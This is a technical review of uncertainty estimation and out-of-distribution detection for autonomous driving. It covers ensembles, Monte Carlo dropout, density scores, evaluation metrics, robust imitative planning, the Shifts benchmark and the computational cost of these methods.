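# Uncertainty Quantification Combined with Out-of-Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving: Robustness Gains and Computational Cost

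## Two kinds of unreliable output in a driving system, and how checks on them are scored

Automated vehicles use learned models, mostly neural networks, to detect nearby road users and predict where they will go. Such a model can fail because a familiar kind of scene is ambiguous or because the scene is unlike its training data. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) addresses ambiguous scenes by estimating how wrong each output may be. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses unfamiliar scenes by scoring how far an input departs from the training data in ways relevant to the model. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID). Researchers have mostly treated the two tasks separately, but some driving frameworks now combine them to try to make the system more robust without exceeding the capacity of the vehicle's computer.

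### The chain from sensors to planning

Many driving systems are a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed a perception module, which produces a list of vehicles and pedestrians with a position and velocity for each. On the test cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company, this module consists of neural networks that detect objects and a tracker that merges the detections across sensors and over time (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, *Shifts*, 2021). A trajectory predictor combines the list with a detailed map and forecasts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. It normally produces several candidate paths with a probability for each, because a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either. The planner uses the forecasts to rule out paths for its own car that might end in a collision (Abdel Madjid,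 Ahmad and colleagues, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, 2025), and it chooses among the rest. A controller turns the choice into steering, throttle and braking.

Each module works from the output of the one before it, so an early error affects the later ones. A 2023 recall filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA describes a crash in which a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus that had pulled out in front of it in San Francisco. The software first detected both halves of the bus. When the rear half then blocked the view of the front half, the software kept basing its forecast on the front half's predicted motion, which was to keep moving. The bus was slowing down, and because the planner relied on the wrong forecast, the car braked too late. An uncertainty estimate that rose for as long as the front half was hidden might have led the planner to brake earlier.

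### Aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and OOD scenes

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from situations that are noisy or could turn out more than one way. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a driver at a T-junction who does not indicate, so no observer can know whether the car will go left or right. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving perception, lists sensor noise, distance, rain, fog and objects that hide one another as sources in perception. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that more training data does not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

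Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data of the right kind helps reduce it. Waymo (2024), another robotaxi company, published an unusually clear example. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the motion of a pickup that was being towed at a persistent angle to the tow truck, and hit it. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the defect as a possible wrong forecast for a towed vehicle that persistently fails to track behind the truck. Random sensor noise is unlikely to have caused the same mistake twice within minutes, and Waymo addressed the problem with a software update. Both facts suggest that the model was missing something.

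In practice, the two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *The Road to Safety* notes that some authors define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best possible predictor would still make, which nobody can compute because nobody has that predictor. Software instead computes the uncertainty that a particular model treats as irreducible, and this figure may be badly wrong when the input is unlike the model's training data.

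High epistemic uncertainty would be unsurprising in an OOD scene, but the OOD label describes the input, not whether the forecast is wrong. Benchmarks have to define which scenes count as OOD. In *Shifts*, the training scenes come from Moscow without rain or snow, and the shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) adds shifts in how vehicles move, which it creates artificially from a second dataset. The city is a rough proxy for whether a scene differs from the training data in a way that matters to the model. A dry, straight street in Ann Arbor counts as OOD even if a model trained on Moscow scenes handles it well.

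Four scenes show why a driving system might want both scores.

- **Familiar and easy.** A car keeps its lane on a dry Moscow street. Uncertainty and OOD score are both low, and rightly.
- **Familiar but open.** A car waits at a T-junction without indicating. The training data holds plenty of junctions, so the OOD score stays low, but any single forecast may be wrong by the width of the junction. Only the uncertainty can give a warning.
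- **Unfamiliar, with a good forecast.** A car drives straight ahead in Ann Arbor. The OOD score is high and the uncertainty low, and the forecast turns out fine.
- **Unfamiliar, with a bad forecast.** A pickup hangs at an angle behind a tow truck. The OOD score ought to be high. The uncertainty may well be low, because neural networks are prone to confident errors on inputs far from their training data, as both *The Road to Safety* and Henne and colleagues stress.

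The Ann Arbor street and the towed pickup can produce the same pair of scores, so the system cannot use those scores to tell them apart when it has to decide. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) concludes that low uncertainty with a high OOD score calls for care simply because the situation is new. Malinin and colleagues observe that a model may be accurate on shifted data and poor on rare cases within its own training distribution, so they want one uncertainty estimate that follows the likely size of the error in both. A single estimate would be the simpler solution if it stayed reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Where it does not, a separate OOD score is a safeguard, though it causes some needless caution on streets like the one in Ann Arbor.

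### Ensembles, dropout and density scores

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a model that engineers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. Where the data settles the answer, the copies tend to agree. Where it does not, they tend to drift apart, and their disagreement serves as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that each of M copies outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for some quantity, such as how far a car will travel in three seconds. The total variance of the ensemble is then

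$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m-\bar{\mu}\right)^2$$

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The left-hand sum is the average variance that the copies predict, an estimate of the aleatoric part; the right-hand sum is the spread of their means, an estimate of the epistemic part. If three copies all predict 30 metres with a variance of 25, the total is 25 and all of it is aleatoric. If they predict 24, 30 and 36 metres, each with a variance of 1, the total is again 25, but 24 of it is disagreement. A system that reads only the total cannot tell an open situation from a gap in the training. Averaging the copies also tends to improve the forecast itself, because each has picked up different accidental patterns and these partly cancel. There is no guarantee of disagreement, though: copies that have learned from the same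 data can share a blind spot.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of outputs from one trained model. Dropout switches off random units of a network, and engineers commonly use it during training to prevent overfitting. Here they leave it on in operation and run the same input through the network several times. Each run, or forward pass, uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different output. The mean of these outputs is the forecast, and their variance measures its uncertainty. Henne and colleagues describe the method as an ensemble whose members share their weights. It avoids training and storing several models, but it still needs several forward passes, and the model must tolerate dropout. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) compared five separately trained networks with five dropout runs of a single network on brain scans, and found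 that dropout itself severely reduced the accuracy of that type of network.

A density score from a Gaussian mixture model needs no repeated runs of the predictor. Most trajectory predictors have an encoder, which condenses the scene around each road user into a list of numbers called features, and a decoder, which turns the features into paths. After training, engineers collect the features of the training scenes and fit to them a probability density built as a weighted sum of normal distributions. The OOD score of a new feature vector h is its negative log-likelihood under that density:

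$$\text{score}(h) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C}\phi_c\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

Here φ is the weight of each of the C components, μ is its centre and Σ is its covariance, which describes its width and orientation. Suppose the training features are one-dimensional and form two equal clusters around 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new feature at 0 scores about 1.6. A new feature at 5 scores about 13.4 because hardly any training scene lies near it, even though 5 is the average of the training data. The score's weakness is that it measures how rare a feature is, which has no direct link to error. *The Road to Safety* notes that in distance-based methods generally, the distance between features need not reflect a difference in how badly the model performs.

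### ADE, AUROC and R-AUC

Average displacement error (ADE) measures the forecast itself. It is the mean distance between the predicted and the actual position over the T time steps of the forecast:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - s_t^{*}\rVert$$

where s is the predicted position and s* the actual one. In *Shifts* a full forecast has 25 steps over five seconds. When the predictor produces several candidate paths, the minimum ADE counts only the best of them, while the weighted ADE averages over all of them according to their probabilities. The choice matters a good deal in open scenes. Suppose a model gives 50% each to left and right at the T-junction, the car goes left, and the two paths have ADEs of 0.4 and 10 metres. The minimum ADE is 0.4 metres and the weighted ADE 5.2, for a forecast that was arguably as good as anyone could make.

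AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates OOD from ID cases. It equals the chance that a random OOD case gets a higher score than a random ID case, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The retention-curve area (R-AUC) measures how well an uncertainty score ranks forecasts by their error. Evaluators replace the forecasts with the true outcomes one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and record the average error after each replacement. The area under the resulting curve is lower when the forecasts with the largest errors are replaced early.

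Six invented cases are enough to compute both.

| Case | Scene | Label | Error (m) | Uncertainty | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car keeps its lane | ID | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B | Car brakes for a red light | ID | 0.4 | 0.40 | 7 |
| C | Car at a T-junction, not indicating | ID | 2.4 | 0.90 | 3 |
| D | Car in a lane for straight on or left | ID | 1.8 | 0.80 | 2 |
| E | Car on an ordinary street in a new city | OOD | 0.3 | 0.20 | 6 |
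| F | Pickup at an angle behind a tow truck | OOD | 3.9 | 0.85 | 9 |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one OOD case and one ID case, in which the OOD case scores higher. The two OOD cases and four ID cases here make eight pairs. With the OOD score, F scores higher than all four ID cases and E scores higher than A, C and D, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. With the uncertainty, F scores higher than A, B and D, and E scores higher than only A, so the AUROC is 4/8, or 50%, which is what random scores would be expected to give.

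R-AUC starts from the average error of all six cases, 9.0/6 = 1.5 metres. Replacing the forecasts one at a time, most uncertain first (C, F, D, B, E, A), lowers the average error from 1.50 to 1.10, 0.45, 0.15, 0.08, 0.03 and 0. The divisor stays at six because a replaced forecast counts as an error of zero. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.43. Replacing the forecasts in the order given by the OOD score (F, B, E, C, D, A) gives 0.58. A perfect ranking would give 0.39, and a random one would average 0.75, half the starting error. The uncertainty score therefore ranks the errors almost perfectly, even though it was useless for spotting OOD cases, while the OOD score is a mediocre guide to error despite being the better OOD detector.

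This example favors the uncertainty estimate because the estimate is high for the towed pickup. If that one reading were 0.15 instead of 0.85, the system would be confidently wrong, and the R-AUC would rise from 0.43 to 0.68, most of the way to the value for a random ranking.

Published descriptions of R-AUC differ in how they treat uncertain forecasts, and this changes the scores. Malinin and colleagues replace these forecasts with the truth, as above. Wiederer and colleagues write that they discard them and average over the rest, but their random ranking scores 0.536, exactly half of their model's average error of 1.072 metres, which fits replacement. If they had discarded the forecasts, a random ranking would score close to 1.072. Replacement assumes a helper who is always right, which is reasonable for comparing scores but optimistic for a car at speed.

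AUROC does not account for how common OOD cases are. About 27% of the *Shifts* test scenes are shifted. On roads where such scenes are much rarer, a detector with the same AUROC can raise alarms that are nearly all false.

### Three meanings of a robustness gain

Papers in this field use "robustness" for at least three achievements, and a method can deliver one of them without the others.

A method can improve detection, so that its score picks out bad outputs or OOD scenes more reliably, without changing the outputs themselves. It can also make the forecasts more accurate on unfamiliar data, and the *Shifts* results show that this can happen without better detection. Averaging five copies of a simple network trained to imitate recorded driving cut the weighted ADE on shifted scenes from 1.407 to 1.299 metres, about 8%, but the AUROC of its uncertainty went from 52.8% to 52.1%, close to guessing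 in both cases. R-AUC combines the two kinds of improvement, because it falls if the ranking improves and also if all the errors shrink while the ranking stays the same. For the same ensemble, it fell by 12% over the whole test set while the average error fell by 7%, so a good part of the apparent improvement in uncertainty came from more accurate forecasts.

The ultimate goal is safer driving, which requires the vehicle to act on the uncertainty score. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a link into a small autonomous racing car. A classifier sorts the track ahead into one of seven layouts and reports the entropy of its answer, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the options. Below an entropy of 2.2, the car runs at the speed its planner requests. Above that, the controller cuts the speed in steps to 90%, 80%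 and 60%, and from 2.6 it closes the throttle altogether. The car slowed in the more ambiguous bends of a regular course and drove very slowly for long stretches of a course with fallen and randomly placed cones. These results show that the driving changed, but not whether it became safer, because the paper reports speed traces and no count of crashes or departures from the track. A car that stops often enough will look cautious even if its classifier is poor. In trajectory prediction, the link between score and driving is even less developed, as Wiederer and colleagues leave open how a planner should use their two scores.

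Any such use must also meet a deadline. Yandex's perception system produces a new set of positions five times a second, so perception, prediction, planning and the check on them share 200 milliseconds before the next set arrives. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout use part of that time for extra forward passes, while a density score reuses features the predictor has already computed.

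## Ensembles used for both tasks: robust imitative planning and the Shifts benchmark

Ensembles were the first method to provide both an uncertainty estimate and an OOD score for trajectory prediction. When Wiederer and colleagues published their own method for doing both in 2023, they knew of no others besides ensembles. They compared it with ensembles taken from a 2020 planning method, which used several models to choose the car's own path.

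### How robust imitative planning works

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, called this method robust imitative planning (RIP). It starts from recordings of an expert driver. A neural network learns from them how likely the expert would be to follow any given path y in a scene x. At each time step it outputs a normal distribution for the car's next position, given the scene and the positions so far. The score of the whole path under model k is its log-likelihood, a sum over the T steps:

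$$\log q_k(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \mathcal{N}\left(s_t\mid \mu_{k,t},\Sigma_{k,t}\right)$$

Here s is the position at step t, and μ and Σ are the centre and covariance the model predicts for it. Each drop of 1 in the score means the path is about 2.7 times less likely.

A planner can work with a single network of this kind, but in an unfamiliar scene the network may give a dangerous path a high score. RIP therefore trains several networks, each on its own random resample of the recordings, and every network scores every candidate path. The planner combines the scores into one number, adds a term for how close the path ends to the goal G, and picks the path with the highest total:

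$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\left[\operatorname*{combine}_{k}\,\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\right]$$

The planner can combine the models' scores for a path in two ways. The averaging rule takes the mean, while the worst-case rule takes the lowest score, so one low score is enough to reject a path. To find the best path, the planner starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the combined score.

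Suppose a car whose models were trained only on right-angled junctions comes to a roundabout. Two candidate paths end equally close to the goal, so the goal term does not affect the choice between them. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Straight ahead at speed | Slow down and go round |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | −6 |
| Model 2 | −2 | −7 |
| Model 3 | −12 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −7 |
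| Worst case | −12 | −8 |
| Variance between models | 24.7 | 0.7 |

The averaging rule sends the car straight ahead because −5 is higher than −7. The worst-case rule slows it down because −8 is higher than −12. A planner with only model 1 or model 2 would also have gone straight ahead. Averaging is still more cautious than a majority vote because it averages logarithms. If model 3 scored the straight path at −20 instead of −12, the average would fall to −7.7 and the averaging rule would also slow the car down.

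RIP uses the variance in the last row to detect OOD scenes. Filos and colleagues expect it to be low in scenes that resemble the training data and high in other scenes. However, the variance is calculated for each path, so a single scene can produce both low and high values, as the roundabout does here.

### Tests on recorded and simulated driving

The test on real data used nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Filos and colleagues compared RIP with the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), which plans with one network of the same type. On 2,073 Boston scenes, the ADE of a single forecast was 3.64 metres for DIM, 3.39 for RIP with averaging and 3.29 for RIP with the worst-case rule, which is about 10% lower than DIM. The error at the final position fell by a similar amount in both cities. This is evidence of better accuracy on new scenes, but not of robustness to a shift,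 because the researchers had to use the dataset's existing split and could not ensure that the test scenes differed from the training scenes.

Filos and colleagues built a second test, CARNOVEL, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. All the planners learned from an autopilot's drives in one simulated town and then had to handle situations missing from those drives. A trial counted as a success if the car reached its destination without a collision or a traffic violation. They also ran an optimistic version of robust imitative planning (RIP) that takes the highest score instead of the lowest.

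| Situation | Trials | DIM, one model | Highest score | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74.3% | 68.6% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47.1% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

Both cautious rules did better than the single model in all four situations. The optimistic version also uses several models but did worse than DIM on turns and roundabouts, so the gain comes from how the planner combines the scores, not just from having more of them. It is unclear which cautious rule is better, because each did better in two situations and the standard errors are often larger than the gap between them (on the unusual turns, both standard errors are about 14 percentage points).

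Even the worst-case rule failed in 58% of the roundabout trials. Good results on an easier test did not predict these failures. Filos and colleagues report that DIM and another imitation-based planner solved the standard CARLA challenge almost every time when trained in one town and tested in another. The second town's roads presumably resembled the first's more than a roundabout does.

To test whether the variance can warn of a crash, the researchers collected 50 scenes per method that ended in one and examined the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found that RIP's variance was useful as a warning and DIM's likelihood was not. Because the sample contains only crashes, it cannot show how often the variance is just as high when nothing goes wrong, and so whether false alarms would be rare enough for a driver or remote operator to tolerate.

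Filos and colleagues also tried to speed up the planner. Instead of adjusting a path step by step, it can choose from a library of 64 typical paths taken from the training drives, which is 20 times faster. This did not reduce performance in familiar scenes. In OOD scenes, for which they had designed RIP, they found the library no use, and they ran their simulator tests with the slower step-by-step search.

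### Asking an expert for help

AdaRIP is a variant of RIP that hands control to an expert when RIP cannot find a safe path. To detect these cases, it checks whether the variance of its chosen path exceeds a threshold. Engineers set this threshold beforehand on separate data so that the system misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases. After the expert takes over, the system adds the expert's actions to its training data and updates the models immediately, which should make it less uncertain the next time.

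In the simulator, CARLA's autopilot served as the expert. On the tasks where RIP had done worst, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge two unsolved weaknesses. The method needs many demonstrations, and a network that learns new situations this way can forget what it learned before. Forgetting is a serious problem for a vehicle, because an update after a difficult roundabout could make it worse at ordinary junctions.

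The combining rule also affects when the system calls for help. In the invented roundabout example above, the car picks the straight path under the averaging rule, and that path's variance of 24.7 may well trigger a call for help. Under the worst-case rule, it picks the slow path, whose variance is 0.7, and continues without help. That is reasonable if slowing down is safe. But if all three models are wrong about the slow path in the same way, the variance stays low and doesn't trigger a call for help.

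### The Shifts vehicle motion data

A year later, Malinin and colleagues adapted RIP to forecast the paths of other vehicles and used it as the baseline for *Shifts*. The vehicle motion part of that dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes, 1,667 hours in all, and was the largest public dataset for this task at the time. Yandex's test cars recorded it in Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia; Tel Aviv and Modiin in Israel; and Ann Arbor in the United States. About 85% of the scenes come from Moscow. About 87% of all scenes are dry, and the rest have rain, sleet or snow.

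In Shifts, a scene's OOD label comes from its city and weather tags, so nobody judged whether individual scenes were unusual. The standard training set has 388,406 dry scenes from Moscow. The test set has 26,865 more dry Moscow scenes and 9,939 OOD scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. A separate development set, used for tuning, takes its OOD scenes from the other three locations.

The standard split leaves out all Moscow scenes with rain, sleet or snow, so every OOD scene in the test set comes from a new city. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how snow alone affects a model trained on dry Moscow streets. Yandex also oversampled scenes in which its own predictor had made mistakes. This makes the dataset a harder test of forecasting, but it probably also makes ID and OOD scenes more alike, because many Moscow scenes are difficult too.

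### Why one score served both tasks

Malinin and colleagues wanted a single uncertainty estimate because they expected errors to become larger and more frequent as scenes move further from the training data. An estimate that rises with the error should therefore also rise in unfamiliar scenes. The car could respond to a high value, whatever its cause, by driving more cautiously or asking a remote operator for help.

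To compute the uncertainty score, each of the K models first generates ten candidate paths for a vehicle. All K models then score every candidate, and the system averages the K scores for each path. It keeps the five paths with the highest averages as its forecast, and the uncertainty score is the negative of the mean of those five averages. Uncertainty is therefore high when the models assign low likelihoods to even the best candidates. One model computes ten path scores per vehicle, while five models generate 50 candidates and compute 250 scores. The number of scores grows with the square of the ensemble size, although a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel.

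The result differs from the OOD signal in the original RIP, which was the variance between the models. An average does not measure disagreement. For example, scores of −5, −5 and −5 and scores of −1, −2 and −12 both average −5. Malinin and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation between models from the average, so that disagreement lowers the score.

The weather forecasting results in *Shifts* suggest that the choice of score matters. The researchers trained ensembles of ten models to predict air temperature and compared several scores from the same ensemble. Total variance, which includes the aleatoric part, detected OOD cases with an AUROC of 66.0%, while the variance of the models' means, which captures only the epistemic part, reached 78.3%. Total variance was better, however, at spotting forecasts with large errors. An ensemble may therefore be able to serve both tasks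 if the system takes two scores from it, though the vehicle motion baseline took only one.

### One model against five

Malinin and colleagues used two types of predictor, DIM and a simpler behavioural-cloning network, both of which learn to reproduce recorded driving. The errors are weighted ADEs in metres on the test set.

| Predictor | Models | Error, ID | Error, OOD | Error, all | R-AUC | AUROC |
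|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 1.104 | 1.407 | 1.164 | 0.293 | 52.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 5 | 1.028 | 1.299 | 1.082 | 0.258 | 52.1% |
| DIM | 1 | 1.551 | 1.883 | 1.618 | 0.458 | 51.8% |
| DIM | 5 | 1.424 | 1.754 | 1.490 | 0.411 | 50.9% |

For behavioural cloning, increasing the ensemble from one model to five cut the average error by about 8 centimetres, or 7%. The gain was nearly the same on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scenes, so the ensemble barely narrowed the gap between them. The error was 27% higher on OOD scenes than on ID scenes with one model, and 26% higher with five.

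Weighted ADE could have exaggerated this gain. Malinin and colleagues point out that at a T-junction it can favour a forecast straight ahead, between the two roads the driver might take. An ensemble could score better by producing more such forecasts. This probably does not explain the whole gain, because the minimum ADE, which counts only the best of the five candidate paths, also fell from 0.880 to 0.824 metres.

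The drop of 0.035 in R-AUC came from both smaller errors and better ranking. The ensemble was only slightly better at telling its good forecasts from its bad ones, with an R-AUC equal to 23.8% of its average error, compared with 25.2% for the single model. If the ensemble had ranked its forecasts only as well as the single model did, its R-AUC would have been about 0.272. Smaller errors therefore account for about 0.021 of the drop, and better ranking for about 0.014.

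It was no better at recognising OOD scenes, with an AUROC close to chance on the test set and 49.2% on the development set. Subtracting the standard deviation to account for disagreement did not help either, and gave 51.4% on the test set. The best result of any variant was 54.5%, from five behavioural-cloning models that also used dropout at inference. Malinin and colleagues suggest that high aleatoric uncertainty in all the scenes hides the effect of the shift. The city-based labels may also be part of the cause.

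Whether five models are worth using therefore depends on the purpose. Wiederer and colleagues put the increase in running time at 400% compared with one model, and engineers also have to train and store all five. Using five models makes forecasts modestly more accurate, but three behavioural-cloning models already brought the average error down to 1.104 metres, nearly three-quarters of the gain from five. The extra models do not improve the detection of unfamiliar scenes, at least with this score and these labels.

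The benefit of ensembling also depends on the predictor. Five DIM models had better weighted ADE and R-AUC than one, but did slightly worse when Malinin and colleagues measured error by the likelihood of the true path, which handles junctions more fairly. Better single predictors have appeared since these 2021 results. In 2023 Wiederer and colleagues matched the larger ensemble's accuracy with one newer predictor, and beat it on R-AUC and AUROC by adding two small modules.

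### Does a driving agent use the information?

RIP's response to disagreement among its models is fixed in advance. A driving agent could instead learn how to respond. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this in CARLA with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward.

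The agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two cars that braked periodically. It could accelerate or brake but not steer, and it earned reward for fast progress and lost some for colliding or running out of time. It saw the road from above as a coarse image. To imitate a perception module that misses objects, the researchers deleted vehicles from this image for stretches of each drive. They removed the car directly ahead, the one behind, both cars in front, or all of them.

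One agent learned with a correct image, a second with only the faulty image, and a third with the faulty image plus a signal showing which deletion was in force at that moment. This signal was better than any real uncertainty estimate because it was always right and specified the kind of fault.

The agent trained on correct images finished 85% of its drives when the image was correct, but crashed every time the car ahead was missing from the image. The other two agents had learned to drive more cautiously, and the researchers compared them over 60 drives in which the faults appeared and disappeared at random.

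| | Not informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Drives completed | 35 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Average distance covered | 133 m | 116 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the car ahead | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average length of a drive, in time steps | 3,818 | 2,516 |

The informed agent used the signal. In one drive that Grabowsky and colleagues describe in detail, it slowly increased its distance when cars in front were missing from the image, and closed the gap to between 10 and 15 metres when only the car behind was missing. The uninformed agent had no signal for when caution was necessary and drove defensively all the time.

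Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent generally finishes its task faster while still taking account of risk. Their figures only partly support the claim about speed and cast doubt on the claim about risk. The informed agent drove faster, but its completion rate was 25 percentage points lower. Its completion rate was also lower when the image was correct throughout, at 60% against 70%. Its drives were shorter partly because so many ended early.

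Most of those failures were probably collisions. A drive that times out lasts 7,500 steps. The average was 2,516 steps, with a standard deviation of 1,799, so at most about seven of the informed agent's 40 failed drives can have timed out. Very few can have failed because the car never got moving, given the distances it covered. That leaves around 30 collisions, more than the uninformed agent's 25 failures in total.

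The informed agent also earned about 16% less reward than the uninformed one, although the difference is within the spread between drives. In principle, extra information cannot hurt, because an agent can learn to ignore it. The lower reward therefore suggests that the agent had not yet learned to use the signal well, perhaps because it had to learn to handle more inputs in the same two million training steps. Grabowsky and colleagues appear to have compared one trained agent per condition, so chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap. More runs would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

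## What repeated forward passes cost, and how well they predict failures in a simulator

The time an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout takes depends on how much of the network it repeats and whether the hardware can run the repeats in parallel. Published timings range from a few milliseconds for a small steering network to almost half a second for a camera-based object detector, so these methods are too slow for a car with some networks but not with others.

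### How the cost adds up

In a hypothetical perception network with five layers that take 5 ms each, one pass takes 25 ms. A new image arrives every 100 ms, and perception shares that time with the modules that follow it. Five copies run in sequence take 125 ms, so each result comes after the next image has arrived. In general, M models in sequence take M times as long as one, which matches the 400% overhead that Wiederer and colleagues give for five models.

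Running the copies in parallel can bring the delay back towards 25 ms, but the computer must then hold five sets of weights and intermediate results in memory and do five times the calculation in the same period. If one copy already uses most of the graphics processor, the others still have to wait. Parallel runs also add overhead. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) timed dropout on a network that estimates distances from an image, with the samples on parallel threads. Two samples took about 10 times as long as one pass of a comparable network without dropout sampling, and 50 samples took about 39 times as long.

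A cheaper option is to repeat only the end of the network. The software runs the early layers once, saves their output and feeds it to the last layers several times. Kamath, Gnaneshwar and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Know Where To Drop Your Weights*, give the total time for a network of N layers when only the last L of them run K times:

$$T=(N-L)\,c+K\,L\,c$$

Here c is the time per layer. In the hypothetical network, the four shared layers take 20 ms and five runs of the last layer take 25 ms. The total is 45 ms instead of 125 ms, so it fits within the cycle.

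In real networks, the layers whose output can be reused across dropout runs are rarely the slow ones. Pitropov, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-MIMO*, timed each stage of PointPillars, a lidar object detector, on a Titan Xp graphics card. Preparing the scan took 16 ms, a small first network 4 ms and the main network 16 ms, for a total of 36 ms. In the versions that estimate uncertainty, the main network took 20 ms per run. Running four complete models on one prepared scan therefore takes 16 + 4 × (4 + 20) = 112 ms. Four dropout runs can share the first network's output, but they still take 16 + 4 + 4 × 20 = 100 ms because the dropout is in the main network.

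Pitropov and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one network on two different scans at a time, with a separate output head for each scan. In operation, both heads receive the same scan, and the difference between their outputs serves as the measure of uncertainty. This takes 45 ms. It also raised mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 62.4% to 64.6%, while the four-model ensemble reached 67.2%. On a second lidar detector, the two-headed network gained almost nothing, and neither detector had enough capacity for a third head.

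Ensembles also add training time. In *Stochastic-YOLO*, Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues (2020) trained five copies of the detector YOLOv3, and each pass through the training data took about 35 minutes. At the 200 passes they used for a single model, each copy would take nearly five days on two graphics cards, and training all five one after another would take about 24 days. Engineers must repeat this training whenever they update the system. The storage an ensemble needs also grows in proportion to the number of copies.

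### Frame rates of driving object detectors

Timings on camera-based detectors mostly match this calculation. *EvCenterNet* (2023) and *CertainNet* (2021) tested CenterNet, a detector that looks for the centre of each object, on the German driving dataset KITTI. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) tested the RetinaNet detector on the American dataset BDD100K. The table gives frames per second.

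| Detector and graphics card | Plain | Five-model ensemble | Dropout | One pass with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet, GTX 1080 Ti | 20.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 (5 runs) | 18.7 |
| CenterNet, Quadro RTX 4000 | 20.2 | 5.1 | not tested | 16.5 |
| RetinaNet, Titan V | 22.0 | 3.4–6.1 | 2.2–2.6 (10 runs) | 9.8–15.2 |

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 cm between results at 20.6 frames per second, and 3.4 metres at 4.1 frames per second. The ensemble on the GTX 1080 Ti takes 243 ms per image, which is longer than the 200 ms cycle of Yandex's perception system. On the Quadro it takes 196 ms, which leaves almost no time in that cycle for prediction and planning. The slowdown is similar on a newer card. In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024), dropout raised the time per image on an RTX A5000 from 35 to 190 ms, even though the detector, EfficientDet-d0,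 is fairly light.

The range for the RetinaNet ensembles comes from when the five models' boxes are merged. A detector first produces many overlapping boxes for each object and then deletes the duplicates. The ensemble ran at 6.1 frames per second when it merged the boxes before deleting duplicates, and at 3.4 when it merged them afterwards. Merging earlier was therefore nearly twice as fast, with practically the same accuracy.

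The fast entries in the right-hand column come from detectors that estimate uncertainty in a single pass. EvCenterNet uses evidential learning, in which the network predicts a distribution over possible answers along with the answer itself. For the width of a box it outputs the width plus three numbers, v, α and β, from which it computes the uncertainty:

$$U=\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{v\,(\alpha-1)}}$$

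Roughly, v is the amount of evidence behind the predicted width. With β = 8 and α = 3, the uncertainty is 2 pixels when v is 1 and falls to 1 pixel when v is 4. CertainNet instead learns a typical feature vector for each class of object and uses distance from that vector as the uncertainty.

On BDD100K, *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* found little sign that slower methods with repeated forward passes give much better results. Its score is higher when a detector gives the correct class a high probability and accurately estimates how far off the edges of its box may be. RetinaNet with an extra output for variance scored 33.3% in a single pass. An ensemble of five such models scored 33.2% or 32.5%, depending on the stage at which their boxes were merged, and ten dropout runs scored 32.3%. The best single-pass result, 36.6%, came from combining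 overlapping boxes more carefully.

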